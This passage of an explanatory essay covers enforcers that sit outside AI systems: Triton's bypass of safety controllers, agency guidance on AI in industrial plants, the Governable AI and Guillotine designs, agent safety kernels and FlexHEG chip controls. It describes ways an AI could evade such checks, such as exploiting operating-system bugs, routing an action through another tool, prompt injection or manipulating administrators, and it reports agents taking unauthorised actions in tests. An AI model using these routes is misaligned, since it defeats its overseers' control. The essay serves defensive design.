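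Once the malware was in place, the position of the key made no difference. ICS-CERT reported in December 2017 that the attackers' commands would work in any key position, and CISA later specified that this included RUN. Chemical Facility Security News (2018), a blog on the security of chemical plants, said this ability might be the critical part of the malware because it bypassed one of the main protections designed into safety systems.

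The other protections did not do much better:

| Protection | How it fared |
|---|---|
| Key switch | Blocked installation except at PROGRAM, but had no effect afterwards |
| Firmware in read-only memory | The stored copy stayed intact while the malware altered the copy in working memory |
| Check of the working copy against the stored one | The malware disabled it |
| List of approved network addresses | An attacker could use the engineers' own workstation, which has an approved address |
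| Signed programs, on later models | An attacker could sign with the certificates kept on the workstation |

The second and third rows show that the gap between a protected copy and a running copy is a practical problem. The stored firmware was in memory that no program could rewrite, so a full reset erased the malware's changes and restored the original. Until then, the controller ran the altered version. The check that should have detected the changes was in the firmware that the malware was altering, rather than on separate hardware.

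The last row gives CISA's assessment of what the attackers could have done, since the controllers they targeted were older. Signing would protect better if the private key were kept on a separate computer in another department, because an intruder on the workstation could then deliver only programs that someone else had already approved.

The Triton attackers' commands could not have reached the controller if turning its key to RUN had physically cut its only data connection. But the plant's operators would also have lost the controller's live readings, which ICS-CERT acknowledged some plants depend on. Blocking only the programming messages would not have been enough, because the malware took its commands from messages that resembled a routine request for diagnostic data, so the attackers no longer needed the programming function.

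A better design would have used two connections. A one-way link would carry readings out at all times, and a separate programming cable would work only when the key closed its circuit. With the key at RUN, no message could reach the controller. If the attackers controlled the workstation, they could still have installed malware during a programming session, but they could not have sent it commands afterward. They would have had to decide beforehand what it should do and when, which is a serious restriction on attackers who are still exploring an unfamiliar plant.

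Turning the key back promptly helps for a similar reason. If engineers need two hours a month to make changes and the key is at PROGRAM only during those hours, the controller is open for 24 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.3% of the time, compared with 100% if nobody turns it back. This would probably stop an intruder who has only one night on the network, but it gives almost no protection against one who has quietly taken over the programming workstation and can wait for the next session.

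### What changed afterwards

Schneider Electric responded with recommendations, which ICS-CERT summarised. It advised plants to keep the safety network isolated, lock the controllers and programming terminals in cabinets, and never connect those terminals to another network. It also recommended that operators' screens show an alarm whenever a key is in the programming position, and that plants remove and secure the key. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published similar advice, which included scanning USB drives and CDs before using them on the safety network.

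The alarm is probably the cheapest of these improvements. A switch in the wrong position is easy to miss, especially behind a locked cabinet door, and the alarm alerts people who are already watching the screens. It would be equally useful on a rule store, but the signal should come from the switch's own wiring so that software on the store can't suppress it.

Schneider also offered to examine data from customers' controllers, tell them whether the malware was present and explain how to remove it. From February 2019, customers needed a support contract for this service. Several suppliers of network monitoring equipment added detection of the malware's traffic. CISA said this might give early warning of an attack but might not prevent it.

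CISA concluded that the controllers' built-in security features did not effectively prevent this kind of attack. It mainly advised using several layers of defence and keeping attackers from reaching the controllers. The malware it analysed did not work on earlier or later firmware, but CISA could not rule out that a modified version, or one that exploited a different flaw, might. In March 2022 the FBI warned that sophisticated attackers would probably continue to target safety systems, whoever made them.

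Triton is one well-known failure, so it can't show how often these measures work. If an intruder gave up because a key was at RUN, the plant might never know, and would have little reason to announce it if it did. Triton is better evidence of how protection fails. The attackers waited for, or happened to find, a time when the key switch allowed changes, then altered something that neither the switch nor the read-only memory protected.

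### New advice on AI in industrial plants

Plant owners are now connecting AI to the systems that safety controllers guard. In December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published advice on how to do this, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment. In the document, "safety" always refers to physical harm to people or property, which is narrower than what a chatbot's safety rules cover.

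The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. Their main reason is that language models are unreliable and can give plausible but false answers. They also warn that attackers can manipulate AI systems into bypassing safety measures, for example through prompt injection. Both concerns are reasons to leave the final decision to a simple controller with fixed limits.

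The advice leaves room for machine learning near the equipment. The agencies note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as spotting unusual readings or maintaining a known safe state. They place language models mostly on business networks, possibly using data exported from the plant.

The agencies recommend supplying that data through designs in which the plant pushes it out and the AI has no lasting access back in. Where the data must go to a business network, they suggest "one-way transfer patterns" and a monitored holding area in between. This is meant to keep the AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant for attackers.

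However, a computer in the plant can push data out over an ordinary connection that still lets replies in. The agencies don't insist on a data diode, and the guidance is voluntary.

Even with a diode, the AI's output may reach the plant through a person. Suppose a model on the business network analyses pump data and recommends raising a temperature limit. If an engineer reads the recommendation and enters the new limit, the AI has influenced a safety setting without sending any data back over the link. The advantage of this arrangement is that the engineer can refuse, but this protects the plant only if the engineer can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. The agencies therefore recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. They also worry that people who rely on AI for long enough will lose the skills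 they need to run the plant without it.

For AI that controls equipment directly, they advise keeping a person involved and having a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. They add that problems can escalate before operators notice them. A person who must approve each shutdown may therefore be too slow, which is a reason to have a safety controller that acts by itself.

### European rules for machines that learn

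The European Union has put some of these ideas into law in Regulation 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines sold in the EU, including ones that move by themselves. It replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027 and, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, also applies in Northern Ireland. The safety requirements in Annex III rule out changes to a machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, even when the machine generated those settings or rules itself. A machine that learns may therefore adjust how it does its job, but it must not loosen the limits that keep people safe.

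The annex allows a remote supervisor only to stop or start an autonomous mobile machine, or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor may do so only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine's own control system must perform the safety functions, even when it is acting on a remote order. The machine must not operate if the supervisory function is inactive.

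An intruder who took over a supervisor's account could therefore do only limited damage on a machine that met these requirements. The intruder could start the machine at a bad moment or keep stopping it, but could not use the supervisory function to turn off its obstacle detection. This resembles the proposal to let a network add restrictions to an AI's rules without removing any, although remote starting goes a little further than adding a restriction. The requirements specify what a machine must do but let its maker choose how. If the maker enforces them in software, a flaw in that software might let an intruder go beyond the three permitted commands.

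Some machines rely on machine learning for the safety function itself. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. According to a European Parliament summary of the regulation, an outside body must assess whether safety components meet the requirements if their behaviour changes through machine learning. The EU thus permits something that the agencies treat with great caution in their guidance, but a system trained only to recognise people near a machine is much narrower than a language model.

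In 2026 the EU changed how this law fits with its AI Act. Both laws could apply to the same device, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the legislators' concern about overlaps. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends both laws and entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the regulation moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so that AI in machines comes mainly under the machinery rules.

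The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for automation, convenience or better performance don't qualify, even inside a regulated product. This rule resembles the distinction engineers make between the controller that runs a plant and the one that shuts it down. But it depends on the purpose the provider declares, and a factory may come to rely for safety on a system that was sold to save energy.

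## How would a separate enforcer for an AI be built?

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most explicit designs for an enforcer for an AI that runs on its own hardware, as a safety controller does. It covers how the enforcer does its check, how the rules are signed and how the computer that runs the check is protected. Wang and colleagues also offer a formal proof that the design works and report tests of a small prototype.

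### Between the AI and the machinery

The main example is a self-driving car. Cameras, radar and GPS report the car's state, an AI decides what to do, and actuators (the steering, motors and brakes) carry out the decision. The AI has no direct connection to the actuators. It sends each command to a separate computer, the controller, where a program called the rule enforcement module compares the command with the rules. The module then passes the command on, replaces it with a safer one or does nothing.

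The module replaces unsafe commands because only refusing them can be dangerous in a moving car. One sample rule sets the largest steering angle according to the car's speed. If the limit at some speed is 10 degrees and the AI commands 40, the module steers 10. This could still be wrong if the AI was swerving to avoid a child, so whoever writes a rule has to choose a safe substitute as well as a limit.

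The module consists of an interpreter, which translates the rules from something close to ordinary language into a formal notation, and a rule engine, which applies them. The rules are in a separate file, so transport specialists could write them and a government agency could approve them without anyone changing the module. They would still have to check the translation, because the engine applies a mistranslated rule just as it would a correct one.

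The notation bans recursion (rules that refer to themselves) and anything probabilistic, so the same command in the same state always gets the same answer. Wang and colleagues argue that engineers could test such a module exhaustively and verify that it has no bugs. But they also suggest building it from existing rule engines such as Prolog, a full programming language that relies heavily on recursion. A small, purpose-built engine would come closer to meeting Anderson's demand for a mechanism that people can analyse completely.

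### How new rules reach the module

Two computers outside the car sign the files, one for the module's program and one for the rules. Both are offline and can stay switched off when nobody is signing. Each signer carries a USB key containing a chip that generates the private key and never releases it. A rule update takes ten steps:

1. The signer plugs the USB key into the rule-signing computer.
2. The signer starts the signing program and asks it to sign the rules.
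3. The program computes the hash of the rules.
4. It sends the hash to the chip in the USB key.
5. The chip signs the hash with the private key.
6. The program collects the signature.
7. Someone transfers the rules and the signature to the module, for example by copying the files.
8. The module computes the hash of the rules it received.
9. It checks the signature with the public key.
10. If the result matches the hash, the module can load the rules.

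The design also allows M-of-N approval, for instance by a majority of a parliament.

The module can detect any alteration to an update sent over the channel in step 7, so Wang and colleagues say that the channel "does not need to be secured". But an intruder on the channel can also withhold an update, and checking signatures doesn't detect a file that never arrived. If the update forbids something dangerous, withholding it keeps the old rule in force. The module also checks version numbers, which should stop an intruder from resending an old file but don't show that a newer one exists.

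The USB key protects the private key from theft, but its chip signs whatever hash it receives in step 4, so malicious software on the signing computer could make it sign the wrong rules. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which an AI agent requests signatures from a hardware key and an attacker steers the agent towards the wrong file. The operator registers the hash of the intended file before the agent reads any outside material, and a later check rejects requests to sign anything else. For safety rules, the signer could compute the hash on a second computer and compare the two hashes before step 5.

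### Three assumptions and an extreme opponent

The guarantees in *Governable AI* depend on three assumptions:

- **Separate devices.** The AI and the system it controls run on physically separate machines.
- **No physical attack.** The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- **Adequate rules.** People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the controlled system from threatening human society.

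The second assumption limits the claim to remote tampering. That assumption would fail if an AI persuaded a technician to do the physical work. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), which proposes a design for isolating dangerous AI models, considers this possible and calls for regular inspections for both added and altered hardware.

The third assumption is the largest. Wang and colleagues weaken it by requiring the rules to cover only current and near-future risks, since people can update them. They treat the completeness of the rules as outside the paper's scope, although a module with inadequate rules would not keep people safe.

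Within these limits, the imagined opponent is the most dangerous AI possible. It is trying to cause a catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", meaning it knows the whole design, including all source code, and can find every vulnerability and work out the best attack.

### The proof and its gaps

In plain terms, the proof runs as follows:

1. Two files with the same hash are the same file.
2. Checking a signature with the public key gives back the hash that the matching private key signed.
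3. The trusted platform, which consists of the controller's TPM and start-up software, loads the module only if that recovered hash equals the hash of the program it is about to run. By steps 1 and 2, this program must be the approved module.
4. The module checks the rule file in the same way, so the rules are the approved ones too.
5. The approved module always corrects commands as the approved rules require.
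6. By the third assumption, a command corrected in this way is acceptable in every state of the car.

It follows that every command the module sends out is acceptable, whatever the AI asked for.

Much of the argument depends on steps 5 and 6, which are both premises. The proof derives only that the genuine module and the genuine rules have loaded, which is roughly what secure boot already offers. It does not rule out changes to the module while it runs, and the module is exposed because it has to read whatever the AI sends. The proof also does not show that the actuators act only on the module's commands.

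Wang and colleagues cover that last point in a separate analysis of nine possible attacks, several of which they dismiss by referring to another. They argue that the AI can't reach the actuators without first compromising the controller's operating system, which the trusted platform protects. They say the platform is "also capable of protecting itself" as long as nobody attacks it physically. They give no further argument for this, and the forged microcode that AMD's processors accepted is one reason to doubt it, since that attack needed no physical access.

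An unaltered operating system can also be insecure. Signature checks can show that the controller started a genuine copy of Linux, but they don't remove the bugs in that copy, and the paper defines the AI as an opponent that knows about all of them. The AI could use one to take over the system after start-up without changing any of the files that the platform checked. The design is therefore safe only if the controller's software has no flaw that the AI can reach and exploit.

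The proof's condition for loading rules also needs correcting, because it compares the hash of the approved rules with itself and so leaves out the file that the module loads. The error is easy to fix and looks like a slip, because the matching line for the module's program is correct.

The treatment of cryptography has a bigger flaw, because Step 1 cannot be literally true. A common type of hash has 256 bits, which allows 2²⁵⁶ possible values. The number of possible files is unlimited, so some files must share a hash. Wang and colleagues set this aside because a chance match is so improbable. But an attacker would deliberately search for a match, so the protection depends on that search taking too long.

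Step 2 is false for at least two of the three signature schemes the paper names, which are RSA-3072, ECDSA and Ed25519. It does describe the basic form of RSA. There, signing raises a number to a secret power, and checking raises the result to a public power, which brings back the original number. Ed25519 works differently. Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *EdDSA*, specify it using points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Leaving out some details, the signer has a secret number s and publishes the point A = sB, where B is a fixed point that everyone knows. To sign a message M, the signer derives another secret number r from the private key and the message, and computes:

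R = rB
k = H(R, A, M)
S = r + ks

Here H is a hash function, and R and S together form the signature. The person checking it computes k again and tests whether

SB = R + kA

A genuine signature passes because SB = rB + ksB = R + kA. The test returns only "valid" or "invalid" and produces no hash, so the proof has nothing to compare in steps 3 and 4.

The usual assumption that nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key would fix this. Wang and colleagues mention it elsewhere in the paper but don't use it in the proof. With it, the conclusion that genuine files have loaded would still hold in practice, but only against an opponent with limited computing power.

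An AI with "infinite intelligence" must therefore still have a finite computer. Wang and colleagues calculate that if each of 8 billion people contributed a 128-core processor, finding a 256-bit key by trial and error would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. This is a good argument against trial and error, but attackers can break RSA much faster by factoring a large number, and a large enough quantum computer could break all three schemes. Nobody has proved that ordinary computers have no fast method of breaking them. If one exists, an infinitely intelligent AI would presumably find it.

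### What the prototype's tests showed

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, planned routes on grid maps with passable and blocked squares. Wang and colleagues generated ten random maps of each size and tested them ten times, with these success rates:

| Map | GPT-4o-mini alone | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5×5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7×7 | 10% | 100% |

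When the model chose a blocked square, the module refused the move, explained the violation and let the model try again until it proposed a legal step. Checking each step against a simple rule can therefore help a planner that makes frequent mistakes reach its destination, though a moving car has little time for retries. It is harder to tell how much the module contributed, because on maps this small even a program that made random legal moves would eventually reach any destination that had a route to it. Wang and colleagues don't report how many moves or retries the model needed, and they didn't test the model with the same feedback but without enforcement.

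They conclude that the design can correct malicious commands as well as mistaken ones. This is fair for a command that breaks a rule, because the square is blocked whatever the AI's reason for choosing it. But GPT-4o-mini was only planning routes, and nothing in the test led it to attack the module or look for another way to the actuators. Newer agents sometimes go beyond what people have authorised. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites an August report by Britain's AI Security Institute that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. Telling such agents to reach a blocked square by any means would be a much harder test.

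The second experiment used integrity checks built into Linux. Linux refused to run the module's program after someone altered it, and refused to open an altered rule file. These results confirm that the checks were switched on and working, but they don't show what happens when an intruder attacks the checks themselves.

In the third, a small program inside the Linux kernel allowed only the module's process to open the actuator port and blocked another process called "malicious_ai". The test assumed a sensible worst case, in which the intruder already had a program running on the controller. The published code identifies the port only by its file name. A Linux administrator can normally create a second file with a different name for the same device, and the code would let any process open it. Identifying the device by its number would fix that gap, but an intruder who controlled the kernel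 could still remove the check.

### Adding a one-way link and a physical gate

The prototype relies on software both to isolate the actuators and to keep out unauthorised rules. The actuators are attached to the controller, and the operating system decides which process may use them. The module accepts rule updates and driving commands through the same input, so an AI that can send a command can also send a fake update. It can't sign the update, but it can look for a bug in the code that reads updates and checks their signatures.

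A rule store in the car would move updates off this path. It would send the signed rules over a one-way link whenever the controller started, and the module would have no other way to receive rules. To install new ones, a person would open the store's physical gate and load a signed file. Some attacks would then turn out differently:

| What goes wrong | In the prototype | With the store, link and gate |
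|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the rule-signing key | The thief can send new rules remotely | The thief also needs someone to load them at each store |
| The signature check has a flaw | An intruder may be able to install forged rules remotely | Forged rules cannot reach the store over the network |
| An intruder withholds an update | The module goes on using the old rules | The network no longer carries updates, so the intruder would have to stop the technician |
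| The AI takes over the running module | The rules no longer restrain it | The same, at least until a restart |
| A signer approves a bad rule | The module applies it | The same |

The actuators need a different remedy. A dedicated processor could run only the module and have the only wires to the actuators, while another processor handled communications and everything else, as the US nuclear regulator recommends for reactors. No unrelated program would then share a machine with the actuator port. Manufacturers could also have the actuators check each command. For example, the brakes could reject any command without a signature that only the module's processor can produce. Checking the signature would add a short delay to every command. *Computation Is Not Authority* (2026), an IETF draft that is not an adopted standard, applies a similar principle, under which other policy programs may contribute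 to a decision but can't replace the final check where the action takes effect.

The link between the AI and the module would have to stay two-way, since GPT-4o-mini could correct its route only because the module reported which moves had failed.

The main cost is the work of updating each store by hand, which would be enormous for cars. Suppose a carmaker has a million cars on the road and an update takes half an hour in a workshop:

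1,000,000 cars × 0.5 hours = 500,000 hours

This is about 250 to 300 years of full-time work for each change to the rules. Owners could press a button in the car instead, which would still stop a thief with a stolen key from changing every car overnight. But most would press it without knowing what the new rules were, and some would never press it.

Temporary restrictions sent over the network would be faster, but they are riskier in a car than in a chatbot because someone who stole the key for them could stop the car from braking. The rules in the store would therefore have to list the actions that no temporary restriction may block.

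### Moving the check out of the agent's process

Most AI agents control other software, not steering or brakes. Their safety checks often run in the same process as the agent and so share its memory. In *The Unfireable Safety Kernel*, Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) argue that this placement is the basic mistake, because an agent that can run code may be able to replace such a check or avoid calling it. They cite an example that the software company Galileo gave when it launched a competing product. An agent in real use had bypassed a check on its output by taking the same action through a different tool.

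Their alternative is a separate program that authorises the agent's actions. They call it a kernel, although it isn't the kernel of an operating system. It has to meet four requirements:

- The agent cannot write to the program, its settings or its stored data.
- Every action with real consequences has to pass through it, because the deployment provides no other route.
- If the program fails or nothing can reach it, the action doesn't go ahead. The agent won't start without it.
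- Every permitted action leaves an entry in a signed log. The log also needs signatures from an operator's key that the program doesn't hold, so outsiders can check its decisions later.

The first two resemble Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. The third prevents an agent from escaping its restrictions by crashing the program that enforces them.

Dobrin and Chmiel require less separation than Wang and colleagues do. Their kernel can run on the same computer as the agent, and they assume that this computer, its network connections and the systems holding the operator's keys are secure. An agent that took over the computer could alter the kernel as well as itself. An operator who misused the signing key could authorise a harmful policy, though outsiders might detect it afterwards.

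The kernel's main program accepts no new types of request while it runs, but some rules, such as which pieces of code a worker program may import, have to change more often. A helper program stores these rules and accepts changes to them while the system is running, but it limits who may make changes and how large they can be. An empty list of patterns means that everything is allowed, so Dobrin and Chmiel treat emptying a list as a privileged operation. A physical gate would be most useful at this helper, at least for rules that change only a few times a year.

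Their formal proof of the working code covers only one small function, which decides whether a program may try to contact the kernel after earlier attempts have failed. The function's three inputs have 12 possible combinations (3 × 2 × 2). A second proof covers an abstract model of how the system's checkpoints behave together. Dobrin and Chmiel tested the code that evaluates rules and checks signatures, but they haven't proved it correct.

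The most realistic test used a copy of a working system that can modify its own components. Dobrin and Chmiel built an attacker that attempted 1,000 changes. The kernel refused all 704 that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the other 296. With the kill switch engaged, the kernel refused 300 more changes, 91 of which were harmless. The attacker could forge approvals and replay old ones, but Dobrin and Chmiel assumed that it couldn't read the operator's key or change the helper's settings. They measured whether the kernel permitted each change but didn't confirm that permitted changes took lasting effect.

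The count of 704 refusals also overstates the evidence, because a fixed rule gives the same answer to every request of the same kind. When Dobrin and Chmiel published, nobody outside the project had attacked a live installation at their request. After they rewrote the kernel in another programming language, the old and new versions produced identical results on 1,000 sample requests, but the first full daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that earlier checks had missed.

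Even an enforcer that the agent cannot reach needs enough information to judge what it is permitting. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, describes two ways a check can fall short. A check on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, can detect that a program is trying to write a file, but not whether the agent had a good reason or was acting on a false memory that an attacker had planted. A check on the agent's stated request may catch the false memory, but it doesn't cover what the tool does once it starts. The paper proposes judging the request first and using the result to limit the tool's system calls before the tool runs. The car's module has a simpler task, because a steering angle means the same thing whatever led the AI to choose it.

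Agents can also make copies of themselves, which cars can't. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) points out that Dobrin and Chmiel's kernel doesn't settle how an agent should divide its permissions among its copies. If an agent may spend $1,000 and each of its copies gets the same permission, ten copies could together spend $10,000 without breaking a rule.

Mickens and colleagues propose keeping the enforcer on the same machine as the AI but separating the two more strongly than a second process would. The enforcer would have its own processor cores and memory, with no wiring between the AI's cores and that memory. The AI would request anything it needed from outside by writing to a small shared area, much as messages reach the safety processor in a reactor. The code that reads those requests would still be exposed to whatever the AI wrote, but even an AI with full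 control of its own cores could not directly read or overwrite the enforcer's memory.

*Guillotine* is a design, not a working machine, and Mickens and colleagues accept that it would make AI models more expensive to run. The enforcer could tighten the AI's restrictions by itself but could not relax them. Seven administrators could also change the restrictions, with five votes needed to relax them and three to tighten them. An AI that manipulated four administrators could not get its restrictions relaxed, and the other three could still shut it down.

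## Can the rules be built into AI chips and data centres?

The designs described so far serve whoever operates the AI. An operator that wants weaker rules can have its own staff open the physical gate. Governments that limit what AI companies may train, and rival states that have promised each other to respect such a limit, need rules that hold even when the hardware's owner wants to break them.

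*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, proposes building such rules into AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large models. It argues that penalties may come too late if a single violation can cause a catastrophe. It therefore requires that nobody can get round the rules, even by taking the hardware apart, without permanently disabling the chip. It also requires that the people who decide on the rules can change them without new hardware.

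*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the political case for this idea, known as FlexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) develops the engineering. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned both reports.

### A second processor beside the AI chip

FlexHEG has two main parts. A small guarantee processor sits beside the AI chip and compares what the chip is doing with the rules, and a secure enclosure surrounds them both. The processor could, for example:

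- limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model
- refuse large computations unless the owner has a current licence
- require a standard safety test during large training runs
- let a model run only on approved chips, with its safeguards in place.

The guarantee processor is an enforcer, but it checks computations, while the enforcers described earlier check an AI's actions. It can't detect how anyone will use a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for flaws in a computer system, which looks the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A rule against deleting backups would still need an enforcer at the point where the AI uses its tools.

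For the stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip, a position they call an interlock. A modified network card could do this job, since it already handles the traffic between servers. Counting the operations behind a model trained on many chips would then take four steps:

1. Every chip restarts, which clears its memory, and its interlock opens a log with a count of zero.
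2. The interlock adds the chip's operations to that count as it works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log. For chips already listed, it keeps the higher count.

The log has a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, giving the correct total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes.

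To get around the limit, a developer might try to stop just below it, save the partly trained model and load it into a new run as outside data. Petrie and Aarne would allow large amounts of outside data in only after an auditor had vouched for the data or a waiting period had passed. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month wait, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which add up to 27 months.

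The guarantee processor could also repeat a random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If it rechecks one operation in 192, it has only a 0.5% chance of catching a single false result. If a developer falsifies 1,000 results, the chance of catching at least one is much higher:

1 − (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995

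Sampling therefore suits limits on training, which a developer can break only with a huge number of operations, but it would do little to enforce a rule that a single action can break.

### Who could approve new rules

The rules would be part of the guarantee processor's firmware, which would accept an update only with enough signatures from a fixed group (the M-of-N approval described earlier). The group could be anything from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. Small adjustments within an agreed range might need fewer signatures than a complete replacement. An update could also change who may sign future updates. Such a change should need the most signatures, because members who gathered enough of them once could shut the others out.

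FlexHEG has no physical gate because the owner's staff would control one. As a result, a thief who stole enough keys could weaken the rules on every chip.

The owner could also decline to install an update that added a restriction. To prevent this, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes that each update expire after a set period, for example three months. All the approvers, probably major states, must sign any change to the rules, but a majority can extend the current ones. With five approvers, any one could block a new rule, and any three could refuse to extend the current rules. Once those rules expired, the guarantee processors would stop the chips from working, so three governments could shut down every chip in the scheme within about three months.

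If licences have shorter lifetimes, new rules take effect sooner, but the owner has to install renewals more often. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, so that nothing can leak out by the same route. A diode pointing inward doesn't protect the rules, because only the signature check would stop a forged licence. The enclosure also has to contain a trustworthy clock, or the owner could keep an old licence valid by holding the clock back.

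### Sealing the chip

Because the owner has the chip for years, the enclosure has to withstand attacks that a locked server room would normally prevent. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if inspectors visit and can act on what they find. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attack and responds by itself. For instance, a fine wire mesh runs through its walls, and cutting the mesh changes an electrical measurement. The enclosure then erases its secret keys and may also destroy the chip by discharging a capacitor through it, blowing thousands of antifuses or igniting a reactive material called nanothermite.

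The memo considers a circuit that needs power to keep the nanothermite from igniting, so cutting the power sets it off. That would stop an attacker from disarming the mechanism by draining the battery, but a battery that failed by accident would destroy a working chip.

Banks and governments already use small tamper-responsive devices to protect cryptographic keys, but AI chips give off much more heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat out through the enclosure without giving an attacker a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also identifies heat as an obstacle and says that adapting existing enclosures may take substantial work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) adds that the fast connections between chips also have to pass through the enclosure, and that there is little evidence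 of how well tamper-proofing works in practice.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. If opening a chip cost $100,000 (an invented figure), a state could afford to open ten, but opening 100,000 for a large training run would cost $10 billion. A software attack that worked on every chip would avoid the cost of opening them.

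### Backdoors, abuse and delay

A processor that can read all data entering and leaving an AI chip would be an excellent place to hide a backdoor, a secret way to spy on or control the chip. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design so that anyone can examine it, then scanning randomly chosen chips to check that they match. They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and following the majority. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

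These measures work best against widespread tampering. If 1% of the chips had a backdoor and inspectors scanned 300 at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But they would almost certainly miss a handful of altered chips meant for one rival's data centre.

The people who hold the update keys might also abuse them. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling AI chips "would have significant potential for abuse". They reply that several major states would have to approve every rule, which would make it hard for any one of them to use the system for its own ends. They add that governments alarmed by AI would probably impose oversight anyway, and that FlexHEG could make that oversight more private and open to scrutiny. The approval requirement would protect well against abuse by a single government, but less well when powerful governments all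 want the same thing, such as keeping advanced AI away from smaller countries.

One safeguard is to guarantee owners a minimum level of use, perhaps at reduced speed, that no update could take away. However, the approvers could not then repair a flaw in this part of the rules without the owners' cooperation, which is similar to the problem with flaws in ROM. Another safeguard is to have the chips report what they have done without blocking anything. According to Petrie and colleagues, this would give states no new power to coerce anyone, but it would also lose the main attraction of FlexHEG, which is that the rules hold even if the owner objects.

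A state that makes its own chips could leave the system by producing ones without guarantee processors. Petrie and colleagues cite a simple model of when it would prefer to stay. The agreement holds if others detect a violation early enough to keep the violator's chance of winning an AI race to 75% or less, states put the risk of catastrophe in an uncoordinated race at 10% or more, and winning is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If keeping the agreement is worth 1, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0, then leaving is worth:

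0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

Leaving and staying are then worth about the same. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 2% would get 1.10 and might leave, so the result depends heavily on what governments believe about AI.

The possibility of chips outside the system also undermines one of the advantages the memo claimed for FlexHEG, that it would remove the need for central chip registries and even human inspections. A year later, Petrie and colleagues' sketch of an international version included a register of all powerful AI chips, monitoring of the factories that make them and physical inspections of the most important data centres.

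Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that had started when the report came out in April 2025 would finish between late 2028 and early 2033, but the report's goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. Replacing network cards and adding seals and cameras to existing servers might take 2 to 4 years if the parts fit together easily, but would give weaker protection.

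The memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one that measures a chip's power use, which is difficult to fake and can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. They also describe how the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using security features in existing processors to produce signed records of how a model was trained. Such a record can show that a developer followed the rules in one training run, but it doesn't stop the developer from doing another run without one.

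Petrie and colleagues expected much of the early demand to come from export controls. In January 2025 the US government announced a framework under which some data centres abroad were to adopt extensive protections for advanced models from 2026. Their report recommended that such policies also require chips to prove their location and respond to tampering, but noted that regulators had no suitable standard for tamper protection on AI chips to refer to.

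### The draft SL5 standard

A group of engineers and security specialists has since begun to write a standard for whole data centres, and published version 0.1 in March 2026 as *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report for protection that could plausibly defeat the most capable state attackers. The draft describes such an attack as equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The standard is meant to let AI companies reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

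Unlike FlexHEG, SL5 assumes that the operator wants the protection. Its main measures are:

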